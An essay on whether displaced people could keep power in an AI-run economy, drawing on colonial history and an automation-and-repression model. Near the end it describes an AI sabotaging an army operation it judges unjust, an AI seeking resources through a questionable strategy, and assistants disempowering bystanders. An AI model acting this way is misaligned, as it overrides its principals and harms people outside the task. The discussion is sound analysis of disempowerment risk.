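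The removals of the 1830s did not worry British investors much either, and they kept buying the cotton states' bonds throughout. They lost their enthusiasm in the early 1840s, when Mississippi and several other states stopped paying their debts to investors like them. For a time, even the federal government could not borrow in Europe.

Assadi knows the Cherokee case and regards removal as a mistake. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Indians to take up modern farming, which needs less land, and to give up the rest in a half-forced sale. Andrew Jackson instead broke the government's promises, which gave tribes farther west good reason to fight rather than sign treaties. The fighting did real harm, mainly to the army and the Indians, but it did not stop the United States from taking nearly everything. Assadi's other examples help the case less than they seem to, because they involve elites who were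 useful to their conquerors, as people in the no-need case would not be. India's princes kept their land under the British because they were useful intermediaries, and Assadi explains in the interview that Aztec royals became Spanish nobles because that made Mexico easier to run.

Assadi treats Tasmania as the closest case to a rational total expropriation, and attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared system of property. The Cherokees had narrowed both gaps. They had a written constitution, a newspaper, treaties with the United States and plantations worked by slaves, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Jackson did not enforce it. The Cherokees were later forced off their land, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 died as a result.

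Zimbabwe is better evidence for Assadi. From 2000 its government seized about 4,000 white-owned farms, and farm output and bank lending both collapsed. Banks had accepted those farms as security for loans, so cancelling the titles damaged the whole credit system. Nobody had lent money against Cherokee title. Human property today is much closer to the Zimbabwean farms, since almost every mortgage, share and bank deposit depends on it. AIs that invested in the same markets could not easily wipe out human claims without hurting themselves. This protection would weaken if AIs came to trade mainly in assets that only they held, with their own registries and courts. The protection would also do little for the many people who own almost nothing, unless governments gave them a stake through public ownership of AI capital.

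People can also lose property while the law still protects it. In 1887 Congress began dividing Indian reservations into private plots, believing that individual title would turn Indians into prosperous farmers. It declared much of the remaining land surplus and opened it to settlers. Many of the Indian owners had little cash, and once they could sell their plots, they lost about 27 million acres through sales, debt, fraud and unpaid taxes. By 1934 Indian land had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million.

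## Revolt and outside allies

People with no work, taxes or land title to withhold can still make a place harder to rule. They can tie down troops, frighten investors and embarrass the government internationally, even without winning battles. In Algeria and Kenya, colonial armies largely defeated the rebels, yet both countries became independent within a few years.

### How France won the fighting and lost Algeria

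France had held Algeria since 1830 and governed it as part of France. About a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims, who had little say in government. Médard's *The military aspects of the Algerian War* reports that when the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954, the army had only 50,000 men in the region, fewer than 15,000 of them fit for operations. More than 20 revolts had broken out since the conquest, and French commanders expected to contain this one too. By August 1956 they had 460,000 men. To reach that number, the government recalled nearly 100,000 conscripts who had already served and lengthened military service to almost 28 months.

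The troops did what the government asked. They built electrified and mined fences along the border with Tunisia, where the FLN had bases. According to Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*, the number of weapons crossing that border fell from about 1,000 a month in May 1957 to 100 in early 1958. Over the years the army also moved 2.3 million Muslims into camps to cut the rebels off from the villages. In one offensive, from February 1959 to March 1960, it killed 33,800 rebels and captured 14,100, leaving about 22,000 in the country. By Médard's figures, the French killed about 141,000 rebels in the whole war and lost 17,000 soldiers, plus another 8,000 to accidents or illness.

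The FLN had long since given up on beating this army. Most of its remaining force, about 30,000 men, waited in Tunisia and Morocco for a diplomatic victory. They got one in March 1962, when France agreed to a ceasefire, and Algeria became independent that July.

The war cost France 54 billion new francs, or roughly €75 billion in 2022 money. That was perhaps 2 to 3 per cent of its national income each year, which a rich country could afford. The political damage was harder to bear. In February 1958 the French air force bombed a Tunisian village, hitting a market and a school, and France had to accept Britain and the United States as mediators. Three months later, settlers and officers in Algiers rebelled because they feared that the next prime minister would negotiate. Their revolt brought down France's constitution and returned Charles de Gaulle to power. In April 1961 de Gaulle asked publicly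 why France should cling to costly and bloody possessions that led nowhere when it had its own country to renew. PSU's *Communiqué du Bureau National* (1961), a statement by a small left-wing party that had always opposed the war, treated this as an admission that Algeria must be independent at once. That same weekend, four generals tried to seize power in Algiers to prevent independence.

Scholars disagree about how much foreign pressure moved de Gaulle. Durez argues that de Gaulle first tried to change the balance of power, at home and abroad, and then gave in to it. Vaïsse, in *De Gaulle and Algeria*, accepts that American influence helped to bring down the previous government but doubts that it mattered as much afterwards. He gives more weight to opposition inside France, de Gaulle's growing impatience and his wish to lead Europe. On either account, defeating the rebels militarily was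 not enough to decide the outcome. Clancy-Smith (2012), in *The End of Empire and the Transnational System*, a review of Matthew Connelly's history of the war, describes an inverse relationship between France's military strength and its bargaining power. This is plausible because every extra division in Algeria also showed voters and foreign governments how much France had to commit to stay.

In the bargaining example, a threat of harm worked only if the modern side stood to lose more than the traditional side. The Algerians lost far more lives than the French and still won, because France could leave. Suppose a colony is worth 5 a year to its ruler and holding it against a revolt costs 7. If the ruler expects the rebels to keep fighting, it saves 2 a year by leaving, however much they suffer.

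The Europeans in Algeria did not have this choice, or did not think they had. They resisted independence to the end, and most of them fled in 1962. An AI-run economy that shared a country with rebellious people would be closer to the settlers' position than to France's. It might abandon a troublesome region, but the people there would then govern themselves without having any say over the neighboring AI-run economy.

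### Why a cheap victory in Kenya changed British policy

The Kenyan revolt was much smaller. Many Kikuyu people had lost land to white settlers, and in 1952 a movement known as Mau Mau began a guerrilla war against Europeans and the Africans who sided with them. It may have had 25,000 fighters, some armed with homemade guns, spears or bows. Defeating them took 10,000 soldiers, 20,000 police and a Kikuyu Home Guard of 25,000, according to the National Army Museum's *Kenya Emergency*. In April 1954 the authorities searched all of Nairobi and detained more than 16,000 suspects. They also forced rural people into guarded villages, where fighters could no longer get food unseen. The revolt was largely over by the end of 1956. More than 10,000 Mau Mau had died, and unofficial estimates are much higher. Mau Mau had killed 32 European civilians and over 1,800 African civilians.

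The yearly costs of the Mau Mau emergency that the colonial secretary gave Parliament (Hansard 1958) add up to about £55 million, including estimates for the last two years. Britain paid £28 million of this, partly as loans, and Kenya's own government had to pay the rest. Britain was then spending about £1.5 billion a year on defence, so the revolt did not come close to exhausting its resources.

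Still, Africans in Kenya first elected members of the legislative council in 1957, and in 1960 Britain agreed to an African majority on the council. Kenya became independent in 1963. The fighters were not the first to benefit, since Kikuyu needed a certificate of loyalty to vote in 1957.

Iain Macleod, who became colonial secretary in 1959, explained in The Spectator's *Trouble in Africa* (1964) why he had deliberately hurried independence. Britain "could not possibly have held by force" to its African territories, he wrote, when a huge force had failed to hold the small island of Cyprus and de Gaulle had failed to contain Algeria. Macleod was answering a fellow Conservative who had accused the government of scuttling out of Africa, so he had good reason to present the policy as unavoidable. But his reasoning fits the financial record, since Britain could afford one revolt costing about £7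 million a year but might not have been able to afford ten at once. Bogdanor (2012), in *Iain Macleod and Decolonisation*, credits this haste with sparing Britain the traumas of France and Portugal. Portugal fought on in Africa until its own officers overthrew its government in 1974.

Rebels in Algeria, Cyprus and Kenya helped to win independence for colonies where hardly anyone had fought. Their revolts had this effect because British ministers expected the next one to be as hard to contain. If the rulers of an AI-run economy put down one revolt with almost no losses or expense, they would expect to put down the next as easily, and people elsewhere would be in a weaker position than before the revolt.

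### Patrons and votes in the Cold War

Mau Mau had no foreign supplier and no friendly border to cross, which partly explains its homemade guns. Algeria's FLN had both: around 2,000 weapons a month entered the country in 1957, and newly independent Tunisia and Morocco let the rebels train on their soil.

The FLN also benefited from the Cold War. In the autumn of 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, embraced the foreign minister of the FLN's provisional government in New York and promised all possible aid. In Beijing, the head of that government asked China for "volunteers". According to *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization* (2001), President Eisenhower then asked his National Security Council whether such an intervention would mean war. The council agreed that if communist regulars entered Algeria, the NATO treaty would oblige the United States to help France. A revolt that had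 shrunk to some 22,000 fighters inside the country could raise the prospect of a war between nuclear powers. This gave Washington a strong reason to want the conflict to end, whatever it thought of the FLN.

That December, 43 African and Asian countries put a declaration on colonialism before the United Nations General Assembly. It called for immediate steps towards independence everywhere and said that a lack of preparation was no excuse for delay. According to *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, called the declaration "nauseating" while telling the British ambassador that the United States would vote for it. In the letter, the British prime minister protested that the Americans would get no credit for supporting a text when they had condemned every part of it. Eisenhower telephoned Herter the same morning to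 suggest abstaining. He also told Herter that he had just met the prime minister of Senegal, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

The Assembly adopted the declaration as Resolution 1514 on 14 December 1960, by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, Spain, South Africa, Britain and the United States (Hansard, 1960). The resolution was not binding, but not even Portugal was willing to vote against it. In a letter mentioned in the notes to Eisenhower's *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan* (1960), Macmillan thanked him for the American abstention.

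Such votes had limits. France's opponents could isolate France, but they did not send an army to fight it. Another draft that month would have had the United Nations run a referendum in Algeria. On Henderson's *Memorandum From the Acting Secretary of State to the President* (1960), Eisenhower wrote that the United States would abstain if the sponsors deleted two paragraphs, including the one on the referendum. The Assembly passed a version without the referendum paragraph.

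The superpowers courted colonised peoples partly to keep them from allying with the other side, and partly because each newly independent country that joined the United Nations got one vote in the General Assembly, the same as the United States. Seventeen countries joined in 1960, sixteen of them African.

### A model of automation and revolt

France and Britain could withdraw from their colonies, but the owners of an automated economy would still have to live near the people it had displaced. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how owners would respond to the danger of revolt. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and either capital or labour can do each one. Owners live on the returns to capital and workers on wages. When firms choose freely between capital and labour, total output is the sum of the two, the same additive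 form as in Restrepo's model. As capital accumulates, machines take over more of the tasks and their owners receive a larger share of the income.

Some workers then get a chance to revolt, and each must decide without knowing how many others will join. The revolt succeeds if the share who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime, which each worker can only estimate. A worker who stays out keeps the wage, w. A worker who joins gives up the wage and bears a further burden, c, such as the risk of injury, but gains a benefit, b, if the revolt succeeds.

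| | Revolt succeeds | Revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join | b − c | −c |
| Stay out | w | w |

Workers who think the regime is weak join, and workers who think it is strong stay out. Somewhere between them is a worker who is exactly undecided. If this worker puts the chance of success at p, joining is worth pb − c and staying out is worth w. The two are equal when

p = (w + c) ÷ b

The undecided worker has no idea whether most of the others have seen more encouraging signs or less encouraging ones, so any turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. The chance that at least 70 per cent will join is then 30 per cent. In general, the chance that turnout reaches some level θ* is 1 − θ*. Setting this equal to p gives the strongest regime that a revolt can bring down:

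θ* = 1 − (w + c) ÷ b

Acemoglu and colleagues focus on the case where θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so θ* is also the probability that a revolt succeeds. With a wage of 3, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 8, that probability is 1 − 4/8, or 50 per cent. If the wage falls to 1, the probability rises to 1 − 2/8, or 75 per cent. Poorer workers have less to lose, and each knows the same is true of the others, so joining looks safer.

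The danger can grow even if wages do not fall, because the benefit of a successful revolt rises in step with capital income per worker. If automation doubles that income to 16 while the wage stays at 3, the probability of success is again 75 per cent.

A single firm has no reason to limit its automation, because its own robots hardly change the regime's chance of survival. Owners as a group would therefore want a state that restrains them all. If it had no other tool, this state would choose the level of automation that maximizes total wages, even if it served only the owners. Leaving the cost c aside, the regime's chance of survival is proportional to wages divided by capital income. The owners' expected income is that chance multiplied by capital income, which they keep if the regime survives. Capital income cancels out, so their expected income is highest when total wages are highest.

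### Why the owners' state turns to repression

The state can also respond to the danger of revolt by taxing incomes to pay for public services that rebels would lose, or by using repression.

As wages shrink, public services have to replace them in keeping people from revolting, so spending on those services has to grow. If workers value each unit of public spending at 3, the best tax rate for the owners is 37.5 per cent when wages make up 60 per cent of national income and 50 per cent when wages have disappeared.

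The soldiers, police and surveillance needed for repression cost a fixed fraction of output, however unequal the economy is. If that fraction is 30 per cent, repression costs owners three-quarters of their income when they receive 40 per cent of output, but only 30 per cent when they receive all of it. Automation raises the owners' share of output, so it makes repression easier for them to afford and redistribution more expensive.

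The table shows this calculation for a fully automated economy with an output of 100, where repression leaves a 5 per cent risk of a successful revolt. The size of the threat is the benefit of a successful revolt divided by capital income per worker. The other figures are what the owners can expect to keep, allowing for the chance that they lose everything.

| Size of the threat | Redistribution | Repression costing 60% of output | Repression costing 30% of output |
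|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 41.7 | 38 | 66.5 |
| 2.5 | 30 | 38 | 66.5 |

With the weaker threat, redistribution gives the regime an 83 per cent chance of surviving and leaves the owners 50 if it does, so their expected payoff is 41.7. That is better for them than repression at the higher price, but not at the lower one.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the state redistributes permanently only if the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive. Otherwise it represses from the start, or redistributes until enough capital has accumulated and then switches to repression. Being able to invent new tasks for workers does not change this comparison. The exceptions are narrow because redistribution in a fully automated economy leaves the owners at most half of output, so repression is better for them unless it costs nearly half of output. The model excludes threats so weak that public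 spending could remove them altogether, and a state might buy those off for less.

Democracy makes the owners' choice starker. Workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax that the government can collect. In a fully automated economy, the owners gain from a coup if

highest tax rate > 1 − (1 − risk under repression) × (1 − cost of repression)

With a risk of 5 per cent and a cost of 30 per cent, the right-hand side is 33.5 per cent. Rich countries already collect about 34 per cent of national income in tax on average. The result depends heavily on those made-up figures, and the model assumes that owners can organise a coup. It leaves out owners who would rather live in a democracy and soldiers who refuse orders.

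It also doesn't allow for combining repression with concessions, which is what governments facing revolts have usually done. Britain offered the Kikuyu land reform while detaining them. De Gaulle announced a large development plan for Algeria in October 1958, a few months before the army's biggest offensive. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention Brazil, which met land protests in the 1990s with some repression and some redistribution.

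Algeria raises a further doubt, because repression there worked and France still gave up. France faced growing pressure from weary conscripts, angry voters and foreign governments, and that pressure would not appear in a military budget. An automated state would have fewer conscripts to worry about, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make repression easier still.

### If a revolt cannot succeed

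The model rests on the assumption that a large enough crowd can bring down any regime. In the paper's main case, a revolt that everyone joins always wins. That is reasonable when the guards are a small minority of people, but it may not be when the guards are machines.

Suppose machine guards made regimes so much harder to topple that θ could be anything from 0 to 10. Even a revolt by everyone would fail if θ were above 1, so the 75 per cent chance of success in the earlier example would drop to 7.5 per cent. If θ were always above 1, the chance would be zero, and the owners would no longer need public services or extra police to protect themselves. People might then live under a government that seldom used force against them but also had no reason to provide services such as hospitals.

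The model also assumes that rebels can confiscate the capital and share out its income. Rebels who captured a copper mine could reopen it with the same miners, but the AI in a captured data centre might not work for them, or copies of it might carry on elsewhere. And if no human owned the AI, there would be no owner to make concessions out of fear of ruin.

In the no-need case, w is whatever people earn in the human-run sector, rather than a wage from the modern sector. People who live comfortably in the human-run sector would be unlikely to revolt because they would have a good deal to lose, while destitute people would have strong reason to revolt but very few resources to do it with.

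Disruption could still be useful without overthrowing anyone, as it was in Algeria. Its value depends on how hard it would be for the AI-run economy to absorb or prevent, compared with how much harm it would bring on the people who carried it out. An economy that can build quickly can also repair quickly and keep spare capacity. People would probably rely on some of the same power and water supplies, so disrupting them might hurt people more than it hurt the AI-run economy. People would also be exposed to reprisals, even if they took no part in the disruption. Most of the 2.3 million Algerians in camps had not been fighting. A credible threat might even give the AIs running the economy their first real reason to move people away from its installations.

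### Whether rivals would want human allies

Several states, companies or AI systems might compete to control an AI-run economy, and some of them might look for help from people, as Khrushchev did from the FLN.

People's support can be valuable to rivals even when their work is worthless. Suppose two rivals are fighting for control of an economy worth 800,000, and the support of the people living there would raise either side's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. That support is worth up to 800 to each rival, four times what all the workers earned in the last row of the strike table, where a strike would have cost the owners nothing.

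But neither rival would pay people more than the same help would cost from machines. If people offered to fight, spy or write propaganda, the price of that help would fall as their wages had. They would do better to offer things a machine cannot copy, such as a vote that still counts, a signature that settles who owns a site, or their presence in a place the other side wants. The new African states had all of these in 1960, and the vote was worth having only because the United Nations gave one to every member. If people want such votes to be worth something later, they would have to keep the institutions that count them.

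Companies already compete for this kind of support. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, the president of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund that opposed strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favoured more regulation. Both sides sought voters' support because voters elect the people who write the rules. Rival AI systems might similarly report on one another to human overseers for as long as the overseers could still shut a system down.

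A rival might also value people only for the trouble they cause its opponent. The FLN kept French divisions in Algeria that NATO wanted in Germany, which suited Moscow whether or not Algeria became independent. This motive could survive in the no-need case, because the patron needs nothing from these people except the damage they do. Relying on such a patron for protection would be dangerous, since it has no reason to want the fighting to end soon.

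Menelik II of Ethiopia bought rifles from Italy, France and Russia while they competed for influence, and used the rifles to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. But rivals can also come to terms without consulting anyone else, as the European powers did at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African ruler. AI systems that could verify one another's promises might reach such a settlement more easily than European diplomats did. If they did, people would lose their allies on both sides at once, as the native nations around North America's Great Lakes did when Britain and the United States made peace.

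Even a generous patron can withdraw its support without warning. Iran began supplying Kurdish rebels in Iraq in the 1960s to weaken the Iraqi government, and in 1972 the United States secretly joined in at the shah's request. In March 1975, Iran settled its border dispute with Iraq and cut off the aid within days. The revolt collapsed before the end of the month.

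## Rulers with human interests

Iran could drop the Kurdish rebels easily because it had only wanted the trouble they caused. Some outsiders helped colonised people for less selfish reasons. Colonial rulers came from societies with churches, newspapers and rival parties, where many people thought slavery and massacre were wrong whoever the victims were. The rulers also fell ill, retired and died, and people with other views replaced them. None of this depended on rulers needing the colonised, so it might still protect people in the no-need case if whoever ran the economy had similar feelings.

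### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried about half of the enslaved Africans who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then tried for sixty years to stop other countries' slave trading. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mainly through disease. By comparison, rich countries gave only 0.23 per cent of their income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

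Patrols, diplomacy and courts made up just 0.05 percentage points of the cost. Most of the rest was business that British merchants and planters lost, much of it to foreign rivals. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

For decades, Britain's campaign against the slave trade achieved little. At its peak, over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, and in total the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). But slavers still shipped an average of about 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade between 1811 and 1850. They could avoid a search by flying the flag of a country that did not allow one, often the United States. In 1850 British warships entered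 Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil finally began to enforce its own ban. Cuba, the last big importer, followed in 1867.

Most Britons had thought slavery immoral since the middle of the eighteenth century but had done nothing about it. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* considers it normal for people to hold a value without acting on it. The people who did act were mostly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, along with evangelicals inside it. They feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. Dissenters also saw the planters as part of the same corrupt system as the aristocracy and the established church, which made Dissenters pay tithes and kept them out of universities. This conflict within English society benefited enslaved Africans.

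The Dissenters made up only about 6 per cent of adults in the mid-1830s, but 21 per cent of voters after the electoral reform of 1832. The two main parties were usually only 4 to 16 percentage points apart, so neither could risk offending them. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. But the abolitionists in Parliament agreed on little except slavery and would not compromise on that, so a party that wanted their support had to accept their demands and got no promise of votes on anything else. When the Whig government proposed in 1841 to stop favouring sugar from British colonies over slave-grown foreign sugar, 33 of its own MPs deserted it and it fell.

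### Whether conscience wins only when it is cheap

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, two years after sugar production reached a record and while its trade with the West Indies was worth more than all its other trade with the empire. This counts against the suspicion that empires acted on moral grounds only once cruelty had stopped being profitable. The historian Eric Williams made a case of this kind in 1944, arguing that the sugar islands were already in decline and that ending slavery suited British capitalism. Many supporters also knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Keeping out cheaper slave-grown sugar later cost British consumers at least £5 million a year for eleven years.

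A milder version of the sceptical reading survives. Conscience could lead the British public to bear a large loss spread thinly over many people, but it was much less effective against the property and power of the elite. The conservatives who gave way in 1807 found abolition easier to accept than a wider vote, because most of abolition's effects would fall overseas. When Parliament freed the slaves in British colonies in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the slaves. In 1846 it gave in to consumers and let in slave-grown sugar on equal terms. Brazil and Cuba then bought more slaves, and slave exports from West Africa rose above 78,000 people a year, close to the record set in the 1780s.

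Kaufmann and Pape suspect that hardly any society cares enough about foreigners to pay this much for their sake alone, and that such campaigns happen mainly as part of a fight to reform the society at home. They have only one clear case to go on, but their failure to find others supports their suspicion.

### What changed in the Congo

From 1885 the Congo Free State was the private possession of King Leopold II of Belgium. His officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect wild rubber, and flogged, mutilated or killed people who brought in too little. Edmund Morel, a clerk at the Liverpool shipping line that served the colony, was one of the first outsiders to work out what was happening. He saw that the ships came back full of rubber and ivory but carried mostly guns, ammunition and soldiers on the way out, and concluded that nobody was paying the Congolese for the rubber.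 A regime of this kind needed human clerks, any of whom might read the accounts and object, but an AI-run economy could keep its accounts without them.

Roger Casement, the British consul, toured the rubber districts in 1903. His report, published in February 1904, caused an outcry in Britain, and he and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association, which campaigned until 1913, as *The Three Lives of the Casement Report* recounts. They used embarrassment as a political tactic, as small indigenous minorities later did. Leopold had to hand the colony over to the Belgian state in 1908, though the arrangement included two million pounds for him. *The Congo*, a United Press Association news report from that August, relays a warning in The Times that Belgium would find its promises hard to keep. Villagers had lost their land, so they could pay their taxes only in forced labour.

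After Belgium took over the Congo Free State from King Leopold II, a colonial charter banned forced labour for private companies and set up a commission to protect the population. The state phased out the rubber tax between 1910 and 1912. EBSCO's *Belgium Confiscates Congo Free State from King Leopold II* notes that the most severe abuses became less common after the takeover.

Much else went on as before. Van Oost and Henriet's *After Red Rubber* describes Aruwimi, a rubber district twice the size of Belgium. In April 1910 its commissioner led troops against villages that refused to collect rubber, and they reportedly killed 167 men, women and children. Three days later Belgium's new king, Albert, said at a colonial exhibition that his country no longer colonised as people had in the past. The state gave up the rubber tax only when hardly any wild rubber was left. Rubber vines die when cut,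 and the district's annual rubber harvest had fallen from 184 tonnes in 1907 to 13 tonnes in 1911, partly because the tax was already ending in some areas. Even the "free" wage labour that followed depended on violence and coercion, according to a history of Congolese labour reviewed by de Goede (2017).

The Congo fits the sceptical reading much better than the slave trade does. Still, the scandal had made officials nervous about the companies, and villagers could sometimes use this. In July 1908, a few months before the takeover, a village guard reported that his village could not deliver its tax of cassava bread because the local rubber company had taken all the women to work. The company's representative insisted that the women had come willingly, but the official who investigated did not believe him. It probably helped the guard's case that the bread was owed to the state. After similar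 incidents that year, the government stopped some of the company's agents from carrying guns or taking armed escorts into villages.

Rule by human officials had both drawbacks and advantages for the colonised. Doctors in Aruwimi described men wading through mud up to their armpits and suffering from dysentery and nervous breakdowns, and Van Oost and Henriet think the strain sometimes led to violence against villagers. But human rulers eventually die or leave office. William Pitt, the British prime minister, voted for abolishing the slave trade but never made it government policy. He died in January 1806, and his successors passed abolition within fourteen months. Leopold died in 1909. Some officials helped the colonised more after they retired. Allan Octavian Hume, for example, left the Indian Civil Service and helped found the Congress party in 1885.

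### If a few people own the machines

Suppose AI does all the work that matters and a small group of people owns it. Those owners could still feel pity or shame, quarrel with one another and leave everything to more generous children. Generosity would also cost them very little. In the largest economy in the strike table, output was 800,200 and workers earned 200 in total. If the owners gave up the same share that Britain did, 1.78 per cent, people would receive about 14,200, or 71 times those total wages. An AI-run economy could make everyone comfortable for a smaller sacrifice than British sugar buyers and merchants made.

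But British campaigners could appeal to the Dissenters, who were neither slaves nor slave owners and had votes that both parties wanted. Most people in an AI-run economy would lack such an audience, because most of the public would be the people asking for help. They would have to find a similar group among the owners, or in a country where elections still decided policy. If nine owners ran the economy and split four against four, the ninth could insist on decent treatment for everybody else. If one person owned it all, there would be no split to exploit, and everybody else would depend on the mood of that person and later of the heir.

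David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised two further problems in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. First, campaigning might provoke a crackdown. Governments can tolerate sit-ins and blocked roads while most people have jobs to go to, but might not if a third of the population had nothing else to do. Second, humans could lose the competition for sympathy. People may come to find some AI systems more interesting and more deserving than other people, and the owners would probably spend far more time with AI than with anyone in the human-run sector. British abolitionists had to persuade the public that Africans were fellow human beings, but they did not have to compete with appealing AI systems for the public's attention.

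Ownership might also become nominal, as the British king's control of tax revenue already is. Duvenaud adds the example of English aristocrats, who had land and connections but largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay defending the disempowerment thesis, predicts that many owners will let their AI systems act on their own, because those who insist on approving each decision will lose money to those who don't. An owner who then felt ashamed of what the systems were doing might not be able to stop them.

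The historical comparison is inexact. Kings lost their power over centuries to other people who organised to take it, and many aristocratic families are still rich. Duvenaud admits he can't conclusively rule out people collecting a small rent from the machines forever.

### AI systems that care about people

If AI systems made the decisions themselves, nobody could count on them to feel shame, get tired or worry about their children. Their behaviour would depend on how people had built them. This could turn out better than human rule, because developers can try to shape an AI system's values before it has any power, whereas colonised people had to rely on whatever sympathies their rulers had picked up from church, school and family.

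MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, make the fullest case for trying. They define character as the stable dispositions that guide how a system acts when a choice is ethically difficult or its instructions don't cover the situation. They give examples of how much can depend on the people in such positions. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a satellite alert of an American missile launch, correctly judged that it was false and did not pass it on. In 1991 the commanders of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup failed. AI systems will increasingly occupy such positions, and a handful of companies now have wide latitude to decide how those systems will behave.

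Such care would appeal to people in a human-run sector because it would not fade as they became less useful. An AI that simply wanted people to live well could act on that wish without needing them or waiting for a scandal.

For this to work, the AI has to do more than obey, because a perfectly obedient system carries out its owner's wishes whether they are kind or cruel. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* therefore argues for giving AI prosocial drives, a readiness to help society without being told to, and expects these to reduce the danger of gradual disempowerment. But somebody has to decide when the AI may put society ahead of the person using it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that researchers who worry about disempowerment may also object to this, because letting AI systems and their developers override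 users could concentrate power in the developers' hands.

Being cared for also does not give people a say in decisions. The Dissenters sincerely wanted Africans to be free, but they knew little about African cultures and hoped to turn freed slaves into pious, orderly labourers. An AI with similar feelings might keep everyone fed, healthy and safe without ever asking what they wanted. To protect people's say as well as their comfort, it would have to value letting them make decisions it thought were mistaken.

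Opponents of a ruler that doesn't age also lose the kind of chance that Pitt's death gave the abolitionists. Companies now replace their AI models every few months, so bad values need not last. But as MacAskill and Davidson point out, each generation of AI will help to develop the next and may pass on its character. That would be welcome if the first generations had good values, but bad values would be very hard to remove.

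### How reliable such values are now

Developers cannot yet be sure that a system has the values they tried to give it. This is one reason Anthropic asks Claude, in its constitution, to accept correction. MacAskill and Davidson have heard from alignment researchers that training a model to have good character also makes it behave better in other situations, which is encouraging but secondhand.

An AI's values can also come from sources its developers did not intend. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that what a model's training text says about AI affects how well aligned the model becomes, so a model trained on a lot of writing about treacherous machines may become more like them. In one of the paper's test questions, an AI that manages money sees rival systems gaining more resources and influence, and it can catch up by using a legal but ethically questionable strategy. In the answer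 counted as misaligned, the AI uses the strategy because more resources would let it do more good in the long run, a justification many colonial officials would have accepted.

An AI can harm people without having bad values. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in small grid worlds where an assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues a separate goal. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's power to act in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated layouts, though nothing in its instructions told it to. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage, so better design can help. A grid world is very different from an economy, but people in a human-run sector would be in the bystander's position.

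### When competition punishes kindness

Even if developers could build AI systems that reliably pursued the goals their designers intended, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people aside, because firms and governments that kept humans involved, or spared resources for them, would lose ground to those that did not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that actors who do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those who do, even if their AI is aligned. This pressure may begin well before AI runs anything by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants.

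AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, which could make competition among them harsher than any among human firms. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on economies of many AIs, discusses the fear that they will multiply until each can barely cover its costs. A system would then have no resources to spare for any value that did not help it survive.

How fast a ruthless AI system would outgrow a kind one depends on how much the kind one spends on people. Suppose two systems start with equal capital and each earns 20 per cent a year. The ruthless one reinvests all its earnings, while the kind one first spends 1.78 per cent of them on people, the share of income that Britain gave up. After sixty years, the length of the British campaign, the kind system still has 46 per cent of their combined capital. If it spends a fifth of its earnings on people instead,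 it has 12 per cent.

Feeding and housing a fixed number of people would take a shrinking share of a growing economy, so treating them kindly should at first become more affordable. Land is the exception, because the more an AI-run economy could do with a field, the more it would give up by leaving it to a farmer. Duvenaud imagines a time when everyone else in the economy considers it "criminally decadent" for a few families to keep an acre to themselves.

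Customers can also be less forgiving than the growth example suggests, because they can drop a supplier altogether over a small difference. MacAskill and Davidson imagine an army using an AI with an exemplary character. The AI reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president then accuses the AI's maker of building an ideological weapon, and the army switches to a rival model that just follows instructions.

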